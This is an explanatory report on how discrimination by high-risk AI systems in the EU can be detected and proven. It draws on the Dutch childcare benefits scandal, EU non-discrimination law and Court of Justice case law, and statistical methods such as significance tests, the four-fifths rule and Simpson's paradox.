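# Detecting discrimination by high-risk AI systems in the EU: bias testing, developers' self-evaluation and independent audits

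## Background: biased outcomes, high-risk systems and who checks them

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system that scores, ranks or selects people puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, banks to judge borrowers, schools to mark exams and public authorities to pick out benefit claims for inspection. In the European Union, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classes these uses as high-risk and requires the companies and public bodies that develop the systems to look for bias and correct it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. A thoroughly documented case of what can go wrong with such systems is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in January 2021.

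### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of their day-care costs, up to 96% if their income is low. The tax administration pays in advance and works out the final amount afterwards, so a parent may have to return money. In April 2013 its benefits office began using a "risk classification model" to choose which new or amended claims an official should examine by hand before payment. The office also used the model for rent benefit.

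The Dutch finance ministry described the model to parliament in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff of the benefits office built it from thousands of earlier claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The software calculated how strongly each of a few dozen indicators was associated with errors. These indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children, the lack of a partner and the distance between home and day care. Every month the software gave each pending claim a score between 0 and 1. Another indicator was "Dutch nationality yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. The average score was 0.05, and more than nine claims in ten scored below 0.2. Officials received the highest-scoring claims, as many as the office had staff to handle.

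Selection delayed the payment, sometimes by months, and exposed the family to very strict rules. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a missing signature or a late personal contribution was enough for the tax authorities to reclaim everything a family had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. Parents whom an official marked as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 were automatically given the further label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" and lost the right to repay in instalments. Much of this harm came from the rules rather than the software, and Amnesty treats the model as one part of the scandal, but the model helped decide which families faced those rules.

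In a second letter under the same title, the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) counted about 79,000 people whose claims officials had examined between 2014 and 2019 after the model selected them. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. In *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* (September 2022), the Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, compared people of foreign origin with people of Dutch origin, using records on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and in 2018. The model selected people of foreign origin 8.39 times as often in 2014 and 5.74 times as often in 2018. Across all forms of checking, they were checked only twice as often in 2014, so a test of the office's checks as a whole would have shown a far smaller gap than a test of the model alone.

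Outsiders discovered the problem. According to the tax publisher Nextens, in 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven found that the tax office kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet, and a day-care centre in Almere complained after half of its parents, almost all of foreign origin, lost their benefit. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip about second nationality in April 2017. That July the tax administration told the authority in writing that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The head of the benefits office did not correct this until April 2019. The authority's report of July 2020, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that second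 nationality was never an indicator in the model, which counted dual nationals with a Dutch passport as Dutch.

Several institutions had come close to identifying the problem earlier. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the office's explanation, replied that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The office did not examine that effect properly until late 2019. By the Ministerie van Financiën's own account, the office's earlier evaluations had covered the technical functioning of the model, the handling of cases and the proceeds, but had given too little thought to the output as a whole. The ombudsman criticised the office's harshness in a 2017 report, which was not binding and which the government ignored. The equality body received complaints for years but opened its investigation only after a parliamentary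 committee had reported at the end of 2020. Courts were of little help because administrative judges review the written grounds of a decision and, as the College voor de Rechten van de Mens points out, do not examine whether an earlier selection was discriminatory. In February 2024 the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to the unjust treatment of citizens.

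### Where bias enters a system

The use of nationality was the most visible fault in the Dutch model, but removing it would not have guaranteed equal treatment. Each choice made in building and using such a system can bias the results.

The examples from which developers build a model can bias it. If a hiring model is built mainly on men's records, its predictions for women will be less reliable. Even plentiful examples can mislead if people got into the files for different reasons. Suppose that 5% of claims in each of two groups contain a mistake. Officials check the first group at random and find mistakes in 5 of 100 files. They check the second group only after a tip-off and find mistakes in 20 of 100. A model built on those 200 files will treat membership of the second group, or anything associated with it, as a warning sign, although the two groups are equally careful. The Dutch office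 took its first examples mainly from claims that officials had already examined by hand. It later added cases that the model had selected, along with some chosen at random.

A model also needs a target to predict, and developers often use a past decision, such as whom a company hired or which claims an official rejected. The model then reproduces the decision-makers' habits. In the Dutch files, "incorrect" meant that an official had found a claim incorrect, under rules that penalised a missing signature. Officials also investigated some groups more intensively than others. Amnesty International describes how an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A model trained on files from such a search reflects where officials looked for errors as well as where errors occurred.

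Even when no one's prejudice has shaped the target a system predicts, that target may be a poor proxy for what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined commercial software that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' future costs as a measure of need, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

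Bias can also come from proxies, pieces of data such as a postcode or first name that partly reveal a protected characteristic (a trait such as sex, ethnic origin or religion on which EU law forbids discrimination). The Dutch model contained a proxy that the finance ministry singled out only in 2022, the age of a person's citizen service number. Someone who moved to the Netherlands as an adult has a newer number than a native of the same age, and according to the office's own documentation, the indicator was meant to show how long a person had been in the country. Proxies may also account for part of the equality body's figures, because the body compared people by origin, while the model scored a person of foreign origin with a Dutch passport as Dutch.

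A higher cut-off score can turn a small difference between groups' scores into a large relative difference in how often they are selected. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the second group's average is half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the first's. A cut-off at the first group's average selects 50% of the first group and 69% of the second, a factor of 1.4. A cut-off two standard deviations above that average selects 2.3% and 6.7%, a factor of 2.9, and at three standard deviations the factor is 4.6. The same scores can therefore produce a mild or a steep disparity, depending on the cut-off that the system's user sets. The Dutch office used a very high cut-off, which was determined by staff capacity.

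Finally, people act on the output. Dutch officials saw neither the score nor the reason for a selection, so they could not discount a selection made on weak grounds. Human review is a common remedy for bias, but the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), warns that the people who oversee an AI system may rely on it too much or miss its mistakes. The benefits office also passed the scores to teams investigating fraud and, in some cases, terrorist financing, although the model estimated only the risk that a claim contained an error. The Ministerie van Financiën admitted that this use contradicted what it had told parliament a few months earlier.

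### Bias, unequal outcomes and discrimination

People use the word "bias" to mean several things. Statistical bias is a consistent error in one direction, as when a model regularly overstates the risk for one group. Unequal outcomes are differences in what happens to groups, whatever the cause, such as a lower share of women being invited to interview or a higher share of immigrants being inspected. Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that someone was disadvantaged because of a protected characteristic, or by a neutral-looking rule that has no objective justification.

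A model with no statistical bias will still select one group more often if that group really does make twice as many mistakes. The Ministerie van Financiën gave a similar explanation for part of the Dutch pattern, noting that people on low incomes receive the highest benefits, but it could not rule out that the model was also biased. Using an indicator can also be unlawful even if it makes a model more accurate. The nationality indicator was included because it helped to predict errors in the office's examples, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged it discriminatory because the distinction was out of proportion to its aim. The equality body treated its ratios as grounds for a presumption of indirect discrimination rather than as proof, so the tax office had to show in each individual case that it had not discriminated.

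### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. In plain words they are:

- biometrics: recognising people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, reading their emotions;
- critical infrastructure: safety functions in road traffic, digital networks and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity;
- education: deciding on admission, marking work, placing students at a level, watching for cheating;
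- employment: targeting job advertisements, sorting applications, deciding on promotion, dismissal and tasks, monitoring performance;
- essential services: deciding who gets public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency calls;
- policing: for example weighing evidence, or estimating the risk that a person will offend or become a victim;
- migration: assessing asylum, visa and residence applications, or the risks that a traveller poses;
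- courts and elections: helping judges to research and apply the law, influencing how people vote.

A system with a listed use is not always classed as high-risk, because its developer can exempt it if it performs only a simple or preparatory task, such as file handling. FRA fears that a broad reading of this filter would create a loophole, since even such a system can harm people when its results are wrong.

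The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider is a company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. If a software firm sells such a tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The firm chose the training examples and the target, while the chain decides how many applicants to invite and what its recruiters do with the ranking. Either can therefore introduce bias, which is why in 2026 the European Union also gave deployers a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect it. One body can hold both roles, as the Dutch benefits office did when it built and used its own model.

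### Three kinds of check

In a self-evaluation, the provider designs the bias test, runs it and judges the result. The provider knows the system best and can fix it before it is used on applicants. But the provider also chooses which groups to compare, how to measure bias and what counts as a pass, and a bad result costs it money.

The customer, or deployer, can run its own check. It has records of the people it hired, refused or investigated, which the provider usually lacks. But it may not have the skill to analyse them, and it has little reason to look for faults in a tool it has paid for and in decisions it has already made.

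In an independent bias audit, someone with no stake in the result uses stated criteria to check a system's outcomes for discrimination. The Dutch case supports the use of such audits, although independence was not enough by itself. The benefits office had the records it needed to compare people by origin, but the equality body, not the office, published the comparison, almost three years after the office had stopped using the model. The data protection authority was also independent, but it relied on the tax administration's answers, which were wrong for nearly two years.

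FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden and found that many did not know how to assess or reduce the risks of high-risk systems systematically. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that lack of knowledge is a problem alongside conflicts of interest. The agency concluded that self-assessment works only when well-resourced independent bodies oversee it. Dutch News (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Dutch government kept a discrimination self-assessment for public bodies voluntary, although members of parliament and the state commission that developed it wanted to make it compulsory.

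Under the AI Act, providers of most systems in Annex III check their own systems and declare them compliant before putting them on the market. Only certain biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body.

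## Turning the law into a claim that can be tested

To test whether a system discriminates, an auditor needs a more specific question, such as whether women who applied to a supermarket chain last year and met the advertised requirements got interviews as often as men who also met them. This question specifies a group, a comparison, an outcome and a population, and changing any of these can make a large gap look small. A provider that tests its own system makes all of these choices, so it matters how far the law already settles them.

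The AI Act requires providers to look for bias but does not define discrimination. The definition comes from other laws, mainly four EU directives that each member state has had to write into national law. These directives already apply to hiring software and, for some characteristics, to credit scores. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

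### Direct and indirect discrimination

All four directives define direct and indirect discrimination in nearly the same way. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". Because of the words "would be", a rejected woman does not always have to find a real man who was treated better. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with the characteristic at a "particular disadvantage", unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

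A hiring program discriminates directly if it deducts points because an applicant is a woman, and may discriminate indirectly if it deducts points for a career break, since more women than men interrupt their work to raise children. The distinction matters most for the employer's defence, because an employer can try to justify the career-break rule, while direct discrimination is lawful only under narrow exceptions, such as when a job genuinely requires the characteristic. For age, however, Directive 2000/78 lets member states permit even direct differences of treatment if they are a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

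Which characteristics count depends on the field in which the system works.

| Characteristic | Work and vocational training | Other education | Public benefits | Goods and services, including credit and housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes (2000/43) | Yes (2000/43) | Yes (2000/43) | Yes (2000/43) |
| Sex | Yes (2006/54) | No | Workplace schemes (2006/54); an older directive, 79/7, covers the main state schemes | Yes (2004/113) |
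| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes (2000/78) | No | No | No |

The gaps in the table affect several uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk. If exam-marking software disadvantages disabled pupils, or a credit model gives older people lower scores, none of the four directives applies. The directives set only a minimum, and many national laws go further, so an auditor has to check the law of the country where the deployer uses the system. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending protection against discrimination by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation beyond work, but the proposal stalled in the Council, where it needs the unanimous agreement of governments.

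Nationality is not a protected characteristic under any of the four directives, although its use was the most visible fault in the Dutch benefits model. The directives also do not cover policing, border control or asylum. A claim in those fields has to rest on national law or on Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers a longer list of characteristics but binds member states only when they implement EU law.

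### Proxies and the Bulgarian electricity meters

A model that has no data on ethnic origin can still sort people by it through a proxy such as a postcode. The leading judgment on this problem, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), concerned electricity meters in the town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000 the supplier, CHEZ, fixed the meters in a mostly Roma district to concrete pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, complained that she could not read her meter to check bills that she thought were too high. CHEZ answered that people there tampered with meters and tapped the supply.

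The Court held that the practice could be direct or indirect discrimination. It was direct if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's inhabitants. It made no difference that non-Roma people also lived there, or that Nikolova herself was not Roma. If the reason was tampering, the practice was neutral on its face. But CHEZ used it only in districts with a Roma majority, which put Roma at a particular disadvantage. It was therefore indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it.

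The Court left the final finding to the Bulgarian judges but listed facts that pointed to direct discrimination. CHEZ had said in other cases that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering. It had produced no evidence of the tampering, which it called common knowledge. It had also treated every household in the district as a suspect for many years.

The same reasoning can apply to a postcode in a credit model. If the developer included the postcode because of who lives there, the bank faces a claim of direct discrimination. If the software selected it from hundreds of variables because it helped to predict missed payments, indirect discrimination is the more natural claim. A near-perfect proxy is harder to classify. The Court described neutral criteria as "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic", so a variable that almost always coincides with ethnic origin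 may not count as neutral.

Lawyers have disputed how far the judgment goes. A commentary from Legal Island found "contradictory signals" in the Court's treatment of direct discrimination. In one paragraph the Court required that ethnic origin "determined the decision", and in another only that the reasons for the decision related to ethnic origin. McCrudden, in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, asked whether the Court had reconceptualised both direct and indirect discrimination. The safest course for an auditor is to investigate both. Figures on outcomes can support a claim of indirect discrimination, but they rarely show why a developer chose an input. Auditors need design documents and interviews to establish that.

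### Choosing the group, the comparison, the outcome and the population

The group has to match a characteristic that the law protects, and the available data often describe something slightly different. In *Jyske Finans*, a Danish lender had asked a customer for extra identification because of his country of birth, and the Court of Justice held that country of birth does not by itself show ethnic origin. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) criticises this line of cases because it offers little to a mixed group of minorities who all fare worse than the majority. Auditors should therefore report results for particular ethnic groups wherever the data allow. An auditor who has only country of birth should expect the objection that it does not by itself show ethnic origin.

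Combinations of characteristics raise a similar difficulty. David Parris, a gay lecturer in Ireland, could not get a survivor's pension for his partner because the scheme required couples to have formed a civil partnership before the member turned 60, and Irish law did not allow civil partnerships until after he had passed that age. The Court considered age and sexual orientation separately, found no discrimination on either ground, and refused to recognise a ground that combined them. If software disadvantages older women, but neither women nor older people as a whole, separate tests by sex and by age will not detect this. An auditor should still report the result for older women, though a claim based on it may fail under these directives.

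The choice of comparison determines who counts as being in a "comparable situation". CHEZ wanted the Court to compare Nikolova's district only with districts where people interfered with meters equally often. According to Cox (2015), a lawyer who represented her, the Court rejected this and compared the district with all other urban districts the company supplied. The narrower comparison would have built the company's excuse into the test and so shielded it from scrutiny. A provider does something similar if it compares only applicants with the same score, or only those who passed an earlier filter that may be biased.

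The outcome measured should match the step being challenged. In *Birgitte Jørgensen v Foreningen af Speciallæger and Sygesikringens Forhandlingsudvalg* (2000), a Danish case about doctors' practices, the Court required a separate assessment of each key condition governing a professional activity. This is a reason to test a ranking tool separately from the hiring process around it. In the Dutch benefits case, the gap was far larger for the model than for the office's checks as a whole.

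The outcome to test can be whether a person sees a vacancy at all. In February 2025 the Dutch equality body held that Meta had unlawfully discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job advertisements to users in the Netherlands. A test that covered only applicants could not have detected this.

Courts choose the relevant population by looking at how widely the disputed rule applies. Wachter and colleagues describe a case in which the Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to the whole of Germany. In another case, a German court accepted figures for Bavaria alone because the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. If a provider sells the same hiring tool to fifty employers, a pooled test across all of them provides little evidence about a claim against one. The model may treat men and women equally on average and still disadvantage women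 at a particular firm, where the applicants, vacancies and cut-off score differ.

### What the Court accepts as statistical evidence

The main judgment on statistics is *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). British law allowed employees to claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. Two women who had lost their jobs after about fifteen months argued that fewer women than men could meet this condition. In 1985, when the government introduced the rule, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it.

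The Court of Justice said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition with the same proportions for women. Absolute numbers were not enough, because they depend on how many men and women have jobs. The national court had to decide whether a "considerably smaller percentage of women" could comply. The 1985 figures did not appear to show this, but the Court said a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it was "persistent and relatively constant" over a long period. The national court also had to check that the figures covered enough people and did not merely reflect chance or a passing trend.

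The gap in the 1985 figures looks larger when we compare the people who failed to meet the condition instead of those who met it. Women met it 89% as often as men, which is above the four-fifths threshold that American authorities use as a rule of thumb. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men failed to meet it, so women were 38% more likely to go without protection. In Britain, the High Court found the effect on women too small to establish indirect discrimination, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords accepted that the lasting gap was large enough but held that the government had justified the rule.

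In other cases the Court has used a different kind of percentage, the share of women among the people whom a rule disadvantages. Wachter and colleagues list judgments in which 80%, 87% and 87.9% were enough, and an opinion in which one of the Court's advisers thought 60% would probably not be. These figures cannot serve as a general threshold because they do not work for small minorities, although they work tolerably well for men and women, who each make up about half the population.

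Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that disadvantages all 10 Black employees. If the test is whether Black people form a majority of those affected, the company can pass by treating 10 of the white employees the same way. It could also avoid a finding of discrimination against women by dividing them into ethnic groups too small to form a majority. Comparing proportions, as in *Seymour-Smith*, avoids both problems, and the researchers urge courts to do so consistently.

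EU law sets no numerical threshold in part because the directives were meant to work in many countries and situations. National courts assess the facts, and they may consider the kind of harm, the size of the group and how long the disparity has lasted. In CHEZ the Court refused to limit indirect discrimination to "serious, obvious and particularly significant" cases. Claimants can also succeed without statistics. For example, the Court found that a German rule favouring job applicants who had done military service disadvantaged women because only men had to serve. Judges have been wary of requiring figures because these are often unavailable for characteristics such as disability or sexual orientation, and because a "battle of numbers" favours the side that can afford better statistical expertise.

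Because of this flexibility, a provider cannot know in advance which gap a court will tolerate, and it can exploit the uncertainty by choosing a lenient limit. A bias report is therefore more useful to a court if it includes the number of people in each group, the success and failure rates, the statistical uncertainty and the trend over several years, rather than only the conclusion that the system passed.

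### When the burden of proof moves

Someone who claims discrimination has to prove both the bad treatment and the reason for it. Dawson points out in *Proving Discrimination* that the reason is much harder to prove. The directives therefore require the claimant to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. A statistical gap can create the presumption, as can other evidence, such as a manager's public statement that the firm will not hire immigrants.

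A claimant can have less to prove when a system is opaque. In *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union challenged a company that paid individual supplements for mobility, training and seniority. Women earned less on average than men in the same pay group, but no individual woman could find out why. The Court held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a worker shows, for a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

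The parallel with a scoring model that no applicant can inspect is close but limited. The women in Danfoss had a union and could compare average pay, whereas rejected job applicants usually do not know one another. To establish the presumption, the women had to show a gap as well as an opaque system, and people outside a company may be unable to calculate such a gap.

A defendant's refusal to provide information gives a claimant only limited help. *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) concerned a software developer of Russian origin, born in 1961, who applied twice for a job in Germany. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She asked for the file of the person it had hired. The Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to it, but that the national court could treat the company's refusal to grant any access to information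 as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. The national court could also consider that the company had not invited her to an interview even though it did not dispute her expertise.

Data protection law has since given people another way to seek evidence. In February 2025, the Court held in a case involving the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a person assessed automatically by a computer can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data. The explanation may reveal a suspicious input such as a postcode, but it does not include other people's results, which an applicant needs to show a gap between groups.

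An independent audit could supply that missing comparison. It would also matter to deployers, because the defendant is normally the employer or bank that made the decision, not the firm that built the tool. If a court presumes discrimination, a deployer that cannot get an explanation from its provider will struggle to rebut the presumption.

### How a defendant can justify a disparity

Once a court presumes indirect discrimination, the defendant can dispute the link between the disparity and the protected characteristic, or accept the disparity and justify the practice. To justify it, the defendant must show that the practice has a legitimate aim, is suitable for achieving that aim, and is necessary, meaning that no less harmful means would achieve it. The harm must also not be disproportionate to the benefit.

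CHEZ met the first condition in principle, since preventing fraud and keeping the electricity supply safe are legitimate aims. But the Court required the company to prove that people in the district had tampered with meters on a large scale, and to explain why a serious risk remained after some 25 years. The high pylons seemed a suitable way to prevent tampering, but it was much more doubtful that they were necessary, because Bulgaria's equality body reported that other suppliers had returned meters to a normal height and used other techniques against tampering. Finally, the Bulgarian judges had to weigh against these aims the insult to a whole district, most of whose residents had done nothing wrong, and the residents' inability to check their own consumption. The Court made clear that it thought the practice would fail this test.

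In Danfoss the Court examined each criterion for the pay supplements separately. The employer could reward training, or readiness to work variable hours in different places, if it showed that these mattered for the employee's specific tasks. It could not reward "mobility" in the sense of quality of work if women systematically scored lower, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work would generally be worse. In Seymour-Smith the Court gave governments broad discretion over social policy but would not accept "mere generalisations" that a rule could encourage recruitment.

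When applied to software, these judgments require more than a general claim that a model is accurate. A bank may legitimately try to avoid bad loans, but it should be able to show how much the postcode improves predictions for its own customers. If a version without the postcode predicts defaults almost as well and halves the gap between ethnic groups, the bank will find it hard to defend the original as necessary. An auditor can compare the two versions, but a court has to decide how much accuracy the bank must give up to reduce the disparity.

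### Whether fairness can be automated

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law cannot give developers a legal limit to program into their software. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious a disadvantage has to be and what evidence to admit, and these decisions involve political values. A developer that builds one measure and one limit into a system takes over decisions that belong to courts and legislators, and it can choose whichever measure makes its product look best.

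The researchers also do not think that courts can carry on as before. Judges have relied heavily on common sense, for example when it was common knowledge that most part-time workers were women. But an algorithm may disadvantage people through a combination of variables that no one would suspect, and its victims may never learn that it treated others better. The researchers therefore want systems to produce standard evidence as an early warning, while judges continue to decide what it means.

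They propose "conditional demographic disparity" as evidence. It compares a group's share of those selected with its share of those rejected, among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as university applicants with the same grades. The measure gives the size of the gap but doesn't determine whether it is discriminatory.

The weak point of the proposal is the choice of what counts as relevant. People could be compared with others who have the same grades, previous salary or postcode, but each of these may itself reflect earlier discrimination. CHEZ preferred a conditional comparison, between districts with similar levels of tampering, but the Court would not accept it as the starting point. The company could raise the tampering only as a justification, which it then had to prove. A provider that applies such a condition before reporting any gap avoids that burden of proof. An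 audit should therefore publish the plain comparison first and the conditional ones next to it, with a reason for each condition.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness measures with the Court's reasoning and finds that both rest on moral assumptions that often go unstated. On this view, adopting the Court's approach is not enough for engineers, because the Court's own idea of equality also needs to be made explicit.

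AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, complicate this further. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act does too little to ensure that agents' decisions are fair, and that it rests on the unstated assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. A statistical test of discrimination depends on similar stability, because it treats many decisions as the product of one rule. If a recruitment agent changes how it searches for candidates from one month to the next, the auditor also has to specify which version of the agent and which period the claim covers.

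## Measuring the gap between groups

A company uses a hiring tool to choose which applicants to interview. Over a year, the tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 110 of 500 women. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the outcome, is 30% for men and 22% for women, a gap of 8 percentage points. The impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 22/30, or 0.73. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, it would have chosen 150 of them for interviews, 40 more than it did.

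The company could describe the same result more favourably by comparing rejection rates. It rejected 70% of the men and 78% of the women, so women were only 1.11 times as likely to be rejected.

### Whether the gap could be due to chance

Even a tool that treats men and women alike will rarely select exactly the same share of each. To see whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor starts by assuming that everyone had the same probability of selection, namely the overall rate of 410 in 1,500, or 27.3%. The auditor then calculates the standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary from one set of applicants to another:

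√(0.273 × 0.727 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) = 0.0244

Dividing the gap of 0.08 by 0.0244 gives a z-score of about 3.3. If the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance in about one in a thousand tests. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which would happen by chance 5% of the time.

Now suppose a smaller company uses the tool, and it selects 30 of 100 men and 11 of 50 women. The rates and the impact ratio are the same, but the standard error is 0.077 and z is about 1.0. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time, so the figures are weak evidence of unequal treatment.

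A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equal treatment when a provider has tested its product on only a few dozen people. Even a company with 100 male and 50 female applicants would have only about a one in six chance of getting a significant result if its hiring tool selected 30% of men and 22% of women in the long run.

An auditor can calculate in advance how many people a test needs. Suppose the aim is to detect a difference between 30% and 24% at the 5% significance level, with 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of that size four times in five. The number needed in each group is:

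(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06² ≈ 855

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many people. Many employers will never have 855 female applicants for similar jobs in a year.

A confidence interval is more informative than a label of "significant" or "not significant" because it shows the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. For the larger company, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 3.4 to 12.6 percentage points, and the interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.61 to 0.89. For the smaller company, the interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.40 to 1.34, so the tool may select women less than half as often as men or a third more often.

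Statistical significance also does not measure how much a gap matters. With 40,000 applicants of each sex, rates of 30% and 29% would give a z-score of 3.1, almost as high as in the original example, although the gap is only one percentage point. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice asked both whether the figures covered enough people and whether the difference was considerable, and an auditor needs a separate number for each question.

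### The American four-fifths rule

Many developers use a simpler test from the United States. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to set out when they would ask employers to justify a hiring test. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC, 2024). The hiring tool fails this test at both companies because the ratio of selection rates is 0.73, which is below 0.8.

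Raghavan and Kim (2024) explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies meant the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to scrutinise, not as a legal definition of discrimination. American courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive and often prefer significance tests. The Guidelines also contain exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has made a group's applicants atypical.

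The rule's main weakness is that it ignores how many people are in each group. Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Its impact ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result. A firm that fills five posts from ten men and ten women cannot pass the test, because three to two is the most equal split. Even with 50 men and 50 women who each have a 30% chance of selection, the ratio will fall below 0.8 for one sex or the other nearly half the time.

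The opposite error occurs with large groups. If a tool selects 30% of 10,000 men and 25% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes, although it selects 500 fewer women than men and z is almost 8. An early statistical study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, found that the rule could often produce both kinds of error.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In the earlier bell-curve example, the cut-off that selects 69% of one group and 50% of the other gives a ratio of 0.72, while a lower cut-off that selects 93% and 84% gives 0.90. A provider can therefore pass by testing at a lower cut-off than its customers will use.

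Raghavan and Kim see further problems when developers use the four-fifths rule as a target while building a model. A court uses the rule to decide whether an existing practice needs justifying, but a developer can adjust a model until the ratio of selection rates reaches 0.8. The adjusted model could still be bad at identifying able women. It might, for example, select men by ability and women almost at random. They recommend combining selection rates with other tests, because a developer has information about the model that a court would later lack.

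The American government is now abandoning the Guidelines. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the federal law against employment discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind its own version, and the National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026. The objection concerns disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, and has no bearing on EU law. But a European provider that presents 80% as a legal safe harbour is relying on a threshold that EU law never adopted and the US government no longer defends.

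### Splitting the figures by job

The larger company in the example had two vacancies, and the overall gap disappears when an auditor looks at them separately.

| | Men: selected / applied | Women: selected / applied | Selection rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 200 / 500 | 20 / 50 | 40% |
| Job B | 100 / 500 | 90 / 450 | 20% |
| Total | 300 / 1,000 | 110 / 500 | Men 30%, women 22% |

Within each job, the tool selected men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arose because 90% of the women and half of the men applied for job B, where everyone's chances were lower. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a gap disappears or reverses once the data are split into groups.

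Splitting the results by job is a fair way to assess the tool if applicants chose which job to apply for without the tool's influence. An employer that needs fewer people for job B will reject more applicants for it, and the tool is not responsible for that. A split by a required qualification can be legitimate for the same reason, if the job really needs the qualification.

The same split can hide discrimination if the employer or its software influenced who applied for which job. For example, the company may have advertised job A mainly to men, or a recommendation feature in the same product may have directed women to job B. Comparing people only within each job would then miss the discrimination, which occurred when applicants were steered towards different jobs. Controlling for previous salary or for the tool's own score can hide a gap in the same way, since either may already reflect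 discrimination.

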